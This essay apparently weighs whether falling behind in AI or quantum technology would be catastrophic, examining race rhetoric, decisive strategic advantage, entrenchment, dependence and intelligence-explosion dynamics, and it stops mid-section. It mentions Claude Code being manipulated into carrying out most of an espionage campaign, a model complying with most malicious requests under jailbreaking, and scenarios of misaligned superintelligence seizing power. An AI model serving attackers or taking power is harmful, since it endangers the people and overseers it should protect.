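# Whether falling behind in AI and quantum technology is a catastrophic strategic risk

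## The claim that falling behind would be a catastrophe, and its premises

The United States, China and several smaller competitors are trying to outdo each other in artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology. Many governments, companies and commentators hold that the stakes exceed those of ordinary industrial competition because a country that falls behind could lose its security, its independence or its say over the future. They make this claim far more often about AI than about quantum technology, usually with the United States in mind.

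US President Donald Trump has stated the claim in its shortest form. On 13 September 2026, a day after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He repeated the line the next day in a social media post, reproduced in full in Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), and added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted three such rebuffs to calls for AI safety regulation in three days.

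Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been blunter on 8 September. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said, as reported in Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI, and indicated that the large US defence budget would not then protect the country.

Neither man said what winning consists of or how anyone would know it had happened. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger American lead before any slowdown, "How far ahead is far ahead?" Nobody had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian concluded from their policies that the implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better. Testing the claim requires specifying what the lead is in and what it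 is supposed to do for its holder.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as the best current versions of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train and run these models on large numbers of advanced chips in data centres. The processing power of these chips is called compute. Analysts usually measure a lead in AI by the months or years a rival would need to reach the same capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) gives a rough estimate that having ten times as much compute as a rival is worth a lead of about one to two years.

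Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Many writers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI because AI systems that do AI research could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability. Nobody knows when or whether this will happen. The paper cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts who put even odds on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters have since moved their estimates to within a decade, and a few say AGI is already here.

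The most important term in the debate is "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The holder could impose its will on all rivals at once and keep doing so, which no state in history has managed. Advocates of racing mostly use milder terms. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority", and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, who quotes Bostrom's definition in a piece for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems hasty, since a country can be militarily superior for decades and still not get its way.

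Quantum technologies use the behaviour of single atoms, electrons and photons (particles of light) for computing, communication and sensing. A quantum computer stores information in quantum states and could solve certain problems far faster than any ordinary machine. Governments worry most that one could solve the mathematical problems behind today's public-key encryption, which protects banking, software updates and much official traffic. Quantum communication sends information, typically encryption keys, in the states of single photons, so eavesdropping disturbs the signal and can be detected. Quantum sensors measure time, gravity, motion or magnetic fields with great precision, which could let a submarine or an aircraft navigate without satellites. These technologies are at different stages of development, and a country may lead in one while it trails in another, so "behind in quantum"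 is not a single condition in the way that "behind at the AI frontier" roughly is.

### Six premises

The strong form of the claim is that a country must race to stay ahead because falling behind would be a catastrophe. Six premises support this conclusion.

1. The technology will be transformative soon. It will change economies and military power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or nuclear weapons, and early enough for today's policy to matter.
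2. One country can be clearly ahead.
3. The lead lasts or grows.
4. The lead gives its holder control over outcomes.
5. A rival's control would be catastrophic.
6. Racing lowers the total risk more than it raises it.

Hardly anyone defends these premises one at a time. Mateusz, who splits the case into four theses, observes that debaters usually argue about whether to race and leave the rest as background assumptions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest reconstruction of how advocates get from a lead to control, which it calls the "dominance doctrine". The doctrine holds that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research. Progress will then depend on the quality of the systems a country already has, so the country with the better systems will improve faster and even a small gap will widen. The leader will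 use its superior AI to develop drone swarms, missile defences that blunt nuclear retaliation, and cyberattacks that disable it. It will then use those weapons, or the threat of them, to stop every other AI programme, making its position permanent.

Take away any one of the premises and the strong conclusion no longer follows.

If AI is useful but not transformative, a country that lags in it loses markets and some military efficiency, as countries have with earlier technologies. Amadori and colleagues describe a large camp of experts who expect roughly this. These experts think AI will replace a great deal of human labour without producing weapons that let one state prevail over all others.

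Being clearly ahead is hard to define because a country can lead in some parts of AI and not in others. Astral Codex Ten separates compute, models and applications. In November 2025 it judged the United States far ahead in compute, with an advantage that carries over to models, and China most likely to dominate in applications such as manufacturing. If one country has the best model and another has the best AI-equipped factories and armed forces, neither has the kind of lead that the argument requires. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, similarly told The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them faster.

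People disagree more sharply about whether a lead lasts. The Washington Examiner opinion article *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate* states, "Falling behind may mean never catching up." The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues the opposite, that AI is a continuous technology with "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage", and that rivals soon replicate each other's advances. If that is right, a country that falls behind would recover after a few bad years, though it could still lose a war during them. The danger would be smaller, because most of the fear behind the catastrophe claim comes from the idea that the loss is permanent.

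Even a large and lasting lead need not give a country control. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where an overwhelmingly stronger power failed to install or keep the governments it wanted, and China is a far harder target than any of those countries. The premise also assumes that a country with a lead in superintelligence would control the superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the point where the dominance doctrine differs from what they call the extinction doctrine, whose adherents expect similarly fast progress and similar power but think the AI systems would end up holding that power.

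Another premise concerns what a rival would do with control. *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, in Homeland Security News Wire, quotes Vice President J. D. Vance's warning that if the United States pauses, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", where P.R.C. stands for the People's Republic of China. A catastrophe here means very large but recoverable harm, such as defeat in a major war or the collapse of a state. Permanent foreign control over a country's future, or the world's, would be worse. It would be close to an existential risk, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what the future could hold. Believing that Chinese control would be terrible does not require believing that American control would be good. Mateusz rightly counts the second belief as a separate thesis, and the case for racing toward dominance, rather than only preventing a rival's,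 depends on it.

The premise about racing is of another type, since it is a comparison. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has stated it almost word for word, in an order on military AI that Homeland Security News Wire quotes: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the fit between what an AI system aims at and what its makers intend. To check such a statement one needs four quantities. Racing changes the chance that a rival ends up in control, and it changes the chance of a disaster that the race itself brings on, such as a war or a loss of control over AI; each of the two outcomes also has a size. Racing lowers the total risk only if

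The case for racing depends on the claim that racing would reduce the expected harm from a rival's control by more than it would increase the expected harm from a disaster caused by the race. The reduction is the fall in the chance of a rival's control multiplied by the harm of that control, and the increase is the rise in the chance of such a disaster multiplied by its harm.

If a disaster caused by racing would be ten times as bad as a rival's control, racing is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of that control by more than ten percentage points for every point it adds to the chance of disaster. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, think its risks outweigh its benefits, because a racing country may be overtaken anyway, may provoke a war, and may lose control of what it builds. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China*, a scholar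 grants that a Chinese lead would be alarming but rejects the conclusion that the United States should speed up. The scholar argues that unregulated AI is the greater threat to the country and that a slower American industry would slow China's as well.

### What a weaker conclusion needs

The premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each of the first five has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). A one-in-three chance of a national catastrophe would still justify an enormous effort to avoid it, though sceptics may take the figure as a refutation. It would not justify the certainty in Bessent's phrasing, or a willingness to accept any risk on the other side of the comparison.

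Much of what people offer as support for the claim that falling behind would be catastrophic supports only the weaker claim that it would be harmful. The weaker claim requires only that AI matters a good deal to economies and armies, even if it does not transform them, and that a country can be behind in it. It does not require a lasting lead, a decisive advantage or a malevolent rival. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026), for example, argues that the United States need not be the uncontested leader but "cannot be a clear laggard". Brookings' first-ranked remedy is a renewed inflow of foreign technical talent, which a person could support while doubting every premise about control.

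Falling behind is worth spending money to avoid even if the harm would fall short of catastrophe. But running a serious risk of war, or of losing control of AI, to stay ahead could be reasonable only if falling behind would be catastrophic.

### Who has made the claim

Most early versions of the claim described falling behind as damaging rather than catastrophic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American alarm to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Within a year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned in its final report that the United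 States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could overtake it within a decade.

Talk of world domination came later. Mateusz dates its rise to 2024 and attributes it mainly to two essays. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that, in a fast intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI and use it to win over other countries. In the same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission has since made a broadly similar recommendation for quantum technology.

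Official language has been less apocalyptic than the speeches. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a race for "global dominance", but in the passage quoted by Homeland Security News Wire, the winner gets to set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". A country could forgo those gains without ruin. According to The Cipher Brief, the US intelligence community's annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026 ranks AI alongside quantum computing as a central driver of power and strategic risk, and describes China as the most capable competitor, intent on displacing the United States as AI leader by 2030. As reported, the assessment does not include the claim that falling behind would be an unrecoverable loss. Politicians, essayists and executives have made that claim most plainly.

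Some people who claim that falling behind would be a catastrophe stand to gain from it. Transformer documents technology companies using the Chinese threat to argue against regulation and for military contracts, and the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against AI safety rules. Such interests are a reason to check the claim's premises, but they don't show that the premises are false, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere.

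Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, the Centre for China and Globalisation, reasons the same way as Bessent, with the countries swapped. NDTV Profit's *Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, quotes him as saying that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and reports that he gave this as the reason for its push toward AI leadership. Gao does not speak for the government, and whether Beijing is racing is a separate question.

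Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and some 190 other states already trail the United States and China at the AI frontier, and they have not suffered a catastrophe as a result. A defender of the strong claim could reply that the lead has not yet become decisive, or that many of these countries are protected by a leader whose intentions they can tolerate. Both replies are reasonable, and both imply that being behind is not dangerous in itself. Any danger depends on how much control the leader's advantage gives it and on what that leader wants.

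## What kind of catastrophe being second would be

Suppose China took a clear lead in AI and the lead gave it real control over other countries. People who would call this a catastrophe have several harms in mind and tend not to distinguish them. China could defeat or coerce the countries behind it. It could use AI surveillance and automated force to make an authoritarian order permanent. It could become the supplier of the models, chips and data centres that everyone else depends on. It could also misuse its AI, or have an accident with it, while other countries lacked AI good enough to protect themselves.

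These harms differ in how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. Bostrom sorts risks on the same two scales in *Existential Risks*. A risk is personal, local or global in scope. It is "endurable" if people can recover from it or cope with it, and "terminal" if it kills them or irreversibly cripples their prospects. An existential risk is both global and terminal. An outcome can be existential even if nobody dies, provided it permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential.

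| Harm | Who suffers it | How large it is | Whether it is reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military defeat or coercion | The defeated country and its allies | Up to millions of deaths and the loss of independence | Usually, unless the victor can prevent recovery |
| Authoritarian entrenchment | People already under the regime, then people in countries it dominates | Loss of political freedom in one country or everywhere | Perhaps never |
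| Dependence | Countries that buy AI and do not build it | Lost income and bargaining power | Yes, over years and at a cost |
| A rival's misuse or accident | Anyone within reach, including the rival | From an expensive cyberattack to human extinction | Yes for most attacks, no for extinction |

Much of the developed case for fearing a Chinese lead comes from one company, Anthropic. Its *2028* (2026) sketches two futures, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead in AI and one in which China is nearly level. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, made a similar argument to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, and Amodei has made it in several essays. Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends, which would hold back its Chinese competitors and widen its market. It asks the US government to tighten controls on chip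 sales to China, to deter Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs) and to promote American AI abroad. But Chhabra told the senators that the company had put security ahead of near-term profit by refusing to serve majority Chinese-owned firms wherever they operate.

### Defeat and coercion

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Amodei, pictures powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses, whose owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. He thinks a nation three years behind could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. The comparison holds only if armies can turn ideas into working equipment about as fast as the models improve. Anthropic asserts that they can, and that a regime whose model gains a new ability in targeting or swarm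 coordination could field it "in weeks, not years".

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejects this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He traced the "weeks" to a discussion of weapons development in the Ukraine war, and he thinks people have overrated AI's role in drones there. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, all of which spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communication, transport and logistics. He also finds China worse than the United States at spreading technology, with its businesses using cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding allows that self-improving AI could spread faster, but he points to an OpenAI team of three engineers who built a product entirely from AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up that code. That example is weak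 evidence about much stronger systems. The historical record is better evidence, though none of those earlier technologies could help with its own adoption.

A country could trail by a year or two without losing much military strength if Ding is right, but it could lose a war before it caught up if Amodei is. Countries usually recover even from defeat, as Germany and Japan did after 1945. To make defeat permanent, the victor would have to prevent recovery indefinitely, and if the loser had nuclear weapons, the victor would first need a way around its nuclear deterrent.

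Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028 is milder than any of this. American models are still a few months ahead of Chinese ones, but the United States has failed to widen that lead to the one or two years that Anthropic wants. The harm comes from China putting nearly equal AI to use faster, across its economy and armed forces, and from Chinese military hackers gaining further access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Anthropic also cautions that the word "race", which it uses itself, can falsely suggest a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. The caution is sensible, and it is hard to reconcile with Bessent's idea that there is no day after tomorrow.

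### An authoritarian order that nobody can remove

Dictators need police, soldiers and informers to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI would remove this limit. Armed drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read the world's electronic communications and list the people who disagree with the government, including those who have never openly said so. A personal AI agent could use what it had learned about someone over years to shape all of their opinions. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not manage.

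If a government of this kind also dominated every other country, its subjects could not overthrow it, and no other country could rescue them. They might be healthy and even prosperous, but they and their descendants could no longer choose any other future. This is why entrenchment can count as existential on Bostrom's definition even if nobody dies.

AI-enabled totalitarianism counts here as a catastrophe only if it is both worldwide and permanent. Amodei thinks it may be the default outcome inside China, with the Chinese people as its most likely victims. He also warns that if several powers had equally strong AI, each could still repress its own population, as the rival empires do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Neither outcome requires China to be ahead, because a government needs better AI than its own citizens have to control them, whatever the Americans have. An American lead would therefore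 not free anyone in China unless the United States used it to keep powerful AI from the Chinese government or to weaken that government. China could use a lead to extend such rule to the rest of the world, but it would need something close to a decisive strategic advantage to do that.

Permanent repression within one country is a local, terminal harm in Bostrom's scheme. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticizes the scheme on this point. It argues that genocide is an existential threat even when incomplete, because people who commit it seek to remake the human condition permanently by removing some ways of being human. The objection works against anyone who takes "local" to mean "minor", but a loss that leaves other peoples free to resist or help is still different from one that leaves nobody free.

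Whether such an order would last is conjecture. Dictatorships have also fallen because of quarrels over succession, economic failure and reform from the top, as the Soviet Union did. Automated police would not obviously prevent any of these. A ruler might entrust the regime's survival to AI systems that outlive him, but it would then depend on those systems continuing to do what he intended.

Anthropic also fears that China could export its surveillance technology and norms. In response, ChinAI cites the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who observe that the internet failed to liberate China, Russia or Iran. By the same reasoning, they doubt that Chinese infrastructure would make governments repressive if they weren't already. This is a good reply to the fear that Chinese technology will turn democracies into autocracies, but a weaker one to the concern that existing autocrats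 would gladly buy better tools to use on their own people.

Ding also complains, more broadly, that Anthropic offers only two futures, democratic leadership or authoritarian rule, and assumes the choice between them will be settled within two years. He is right that the paper leaves out many other outcomes, including one in which China keeps pace and most other countries stay as free as they were. His jibe that Anthropic keeps postponing the date is weaker, because Amodei's earlier forecast of transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 is consistent with its arriving by 2028.

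### Who would hold the power at home

The argument about enforcers also applies within the United States. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage over other states. They point out that whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a few people. A race would increase this danger because it favours quick, secret development with little political oversight. Amadori and colleagues also doubt that a state that won such a race could count on remaining stable at home.

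Amodei concedes much of this. Among the actors he fears, he ranks democracies with strong AI directly after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. His main worry about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes banning the use of such weapons inside the United States, creating an "off switch" that judges or a legal review panel might hold, and giving anyone facing government action the right to use AI as capable as the government's. All of these would be hard to enforce against a government that already had the drones. The Decoder, a technology news site, raises a more immediate concern. Claude runs in classified networks through the data company Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to track down migrants. The site says this does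 not fundamentally contradict Amodei's limits, but that his products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

Defenders of an American lead can answer that the United States starts with elections, courts and a professional army, while China starts with a one-party state. That difference is real, and the importance of who wins depends on how much it changes the risk of lasting dictatorship. Suppose, with invented figures, that this risk would be 60 per cent under Chinese dominance and 20 per cent under American dominance. The identity of the winner then changes the risk by 40 percentage points, not the 60 implied by arguments that consider only the horror of a Chinese victory. If a hurried and secret American project raised the American figure to 35 per cent, the difference would fall to 25 points.

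### Dependence

Chhabra told the Senate that China wants to be independent of foreign inputs while making the rest of the world dependent on its products. In Anthropic's bad scenario, Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running cheap models that are good enough, and Beijing gains significant influence over those markets.

China's experience suggests how much such dependence hurts. According to Chhabra, it imported more than $400 billion of semiconductors in 2024, more than it spent on oil or any other good. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Chinese AI companies complain about the shortage, yet Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months" and says it would be larger without smuggling, rented foreign data centres and distillation. China has retaliated by rationing rare earths and magnets. The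 American controls are perhaps the strictest technology controls in force, and they have caused China delay and expense. But China has found workarounds and ways to retaliate, and a smaller country would have fewer of both.

The suppliers are also harder to separate than talk of an American or a Chinese "stack" implies. ChinAI notes that Perplexity, an American AI company, offers its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, and earlier offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove censorship.

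Dependence can therefore be costly and humiliating without being catastrophic, let alone existential. The country keeps its people and institutions, and remains free to change supplier or build its own technology. Dependence would be worse if the supplier's AI ran the army, the power grid and the civil service, because the supplier could then coerce the country into almost any concession by threatening to switch it off.

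### Misuse and accidents

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had it first and could have used it to attack American infrastructure. Ding thinks this argument has some validity because China regulates how vulnerabilities are reported, but he finds the rules ambiguous. He is also unconvinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

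A lead in AI offers only partial protection, because a country that is well ahead can still be harmed by misuse of its own models or by the models its rival releases. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it believes was a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, in which Anthropic's own Claude Code carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. According to Chhabra, the attackers had manipulated the leading country's product into working for them. Weak safeguards in trailing models are also dangerous. US government testers found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when they used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to evade a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the files needed to run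 a model, and users can then remove any safeguards.

Being ahead helps even less in biology. Amodei expects defence to stay weak there because pathogens spread by themselves, while detection and vaccination require people to organise quickly. His extreme case is "mirror life", organisms built from molecules of the opposite handedness to those in all known life. Existing organisms might be unable to digest mirror life, which in the worst case could crowd out everything else. A misaligned superintelligence would also threaten people across borders, and the country that built it would have no more protection than the country that came second.

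Whether building superintelligence first looks rational can depend on how much worse one considers human extinction than foreign domination. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and causing human extinction, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. A state that considers subjection as bad as extinction will build. But if a Chinese project carried the same 10 per cent risk of extinction, holding back would bring a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of subjection. Building would then be the better choice only if extinction were less than 2.25 times as bad as subjection. Someone may accept that ratio if they expect foreign rule to last for ever, but should not if they expect it to end within a few generations. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing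 the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

### Beijing and the middle powers

The American programme looks to Beijing much like the threat that Americans describe. Katzke and Futerman infer that a nuclear-armed rival would rationally regard an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. Amodei wants democracies to deny China chips, contain autocracies, and use intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" those autocracies from the inside. He has also written hopefully of an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Such a collapse would be a catastrophe for China's ruling communist party but not necessarily for the Chinese people, who might gain from political change, though they too could lose a war or their country's independence. Xi Jinping told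 the Politburo in April 2025 that China must "face up to the gap" and "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra quotes these remarks as evidence of ambition, but they could equally reflect a fear of being second.

Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, suggests that once an American victory was certain, Washington would reassure Beijing by offering China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs. But nobody could hold a state with a decisive advantage to such a promise, and Americans would hardly accept the same offer from China.

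Britain, India and Brazil will be behind whoever leads, so what matters to them is who leads and on what terms. Amodei proposes a coalition whose members share chips and defend one another, keep full authority over their own affairs and reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would deny chips to adversaries and make staying outside less and less attractive. Chhabra says allies should buy American models running on American chips in American data centres. An ally that agreed would depend on the United States much as Chhabra fears others will depend on China. It might still prefer a supplier that answers to courts and voters, but it would bargain from a stronger position while two suppliers competed for its business than after either had won. Middle powers therefore have a reason to fear a decisive American victory as well as a Chinese one.

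## Whether a lead in AI grows or fades

The dominance doctrine claims that even a small lead in AI would widen by itself. This claim rests largely on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine far cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the field as divided on whether such an explosion is possible, and on its timing and risks. Copying, meanwhile, narrows a lead, because a trailing country can often reproduce the leader's expensive discoveries cheaply.

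### What a seven-month lag amounts to

In a hypothetical case where AI capability doubles every four months and a rival is seven months behind, the leader's systems are 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, times as capable as the rival's. That ratio stays the same as long as both sides keep this pace, but the absolute gap widens. A leader at 100 and a rival at 30 would reach 800 and 240 a year later.

In the next case, AI takes over the research and the leader's capability doubles every month. If the rival follows the same path seven months later, the ratio rises to 2^7, or 128. The rise takes seven months because the rival is still improving at the old pace during that time. The table shows this case, with the leader's capability set to 1 when the speed-up begins. It assumes that the leader hits some limit after seven months and stops improving.

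| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 7 | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| 10 | 128 | 8 | 16 |
| 14 | 128 | 128 | 1 |

The rival stays seven months behind until the leader hits a limit and stops, but the leader's advantage grows from modest to enormous and then disappears. The ratio would stay at 128 if there were no limit. Because there is one, the leader has overwhelming superiority for a few months, and its lead matters only if it can do something irreversible in that time.

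These numbers also depend on what is doubling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that there is no agreed measure of intelligence, and that recent economic models mostly track how efficiently AI uses its computing power. Such models describe what he calls a "labour explosion", in which the leader gets many more AI workers but not necessarily cleverer ones. A country with 128 times as many AI researchers as its rival would have a great advantage, but it would not make 128 times as many discoveries, because researchers duplicate each other's work and the easier discoveries are made first.

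### How AI research could feed on itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions needed for a lead in AI to reinforce itself. Its model starts from algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute developers need to reach a given capability. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements sooner. But improvements tend to get harder to find as research advances.

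To see which tendency prevails, they ask how much a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency changes the rate at which new improvements arrive. Part of the effect is direct, since existing discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The rest comes from better algorithms making AI more capable, which speeds up discovery. This second part equals the percentage by which the rise in efficiency increases capability, multiplied by the percentage by which each 1 per cent of extra capability speeds up discovery. If the two parts add up to more than 1 per cent, progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of staff and chips, which the economists call self-sustaining acceleration. If they add up to exactly 1 per cent, growth is exponential. If they add up to less, a burst of progress fades.

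Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. Progress could slow down even after AI took over all AI research, if each discovery made the next one hard enough.

The loop can also weaken as it runs. AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Even a vast number of AI researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. AI might also speed up only part of the work. If two steps in training each use half the compute, eliminating the compute needed for one only halves the total, and progress then stalls until AI can help with the other step.

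Time is a further constraint, and Ord thinks the standard models neglect it. They treat improvement as continuous, but a new AI system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help to build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He illustrates its importance with an old thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers run on computers and double the speed of those computers first in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. By the end of the fourth year they have doubled it infinitely many times. But if no doubling can take less than a month, they manage only six doublings in those four years, and one a month after that. Ord proves that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and he thinks it very unlikely that it could. Growth could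 still be faster than exponential, so his result offers little reassurance to a country that is behind.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar limit from a reproduction number for AI progress, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares how strongly an improvement boosts later research with how quickly further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the improvement dies away. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, a small edge cannot double faster than every six months, whatever the leader spends. More money and chips speed up research, but in the simplest form of the model they do not change whether the number is above 1.

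Burtsev also shows how a burst could end. As developers use up the possibilities of one approach, further progress becomes harder until the reproduction number falls back below 1. A rival that is further behind would still find progress easier and could close some of the gap. A new scientific idea could restart the process for whoever had it.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many tests on one scale. On past trends, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. They assume that raising research effort by some factor eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by the same factor, because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if those 6.5 points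 make research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15 per cent more productive for each point.

The economists estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. The economists think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point lower.

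However, the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point was probably rising during that time. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. That assumption is extreme, and the calculation accepts what the engineers reported, but it shows that the average can be below the threshold even if the loop has recently crossed it. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

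Other evidence shows that AI is doing more of the research, but not how much faster the research is going. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic had AI and human researchers make the same kinds of research decisions, and Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, though, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. If engineers are producing several times as much but the research overall is less than twice as fast, it is probably limited by something other than engineering,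 such as compute for experiments or the choice of what to try.

A country can also increase its lead without a self-sustaining feedback loop. In Burtsev's model, feedback too weak to amplify itself still brings AGI forward by almost three years compared with no feedback. His parameters are illustrative, so the number of years means little, but a leader can gain from weak feedback if its rival has none, although the extra gain does not compound.

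### How laggards catch up

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) disputes the idea that a lead in AI lasts. He argues that governments that abandon safety rules to move faster assume a short burst of speed will turn into a durable lead. They reason that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars, export controls deny rivals the best chips, and customers rarely switch once they have built a model into their software. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any of this to hold a rival back for long.

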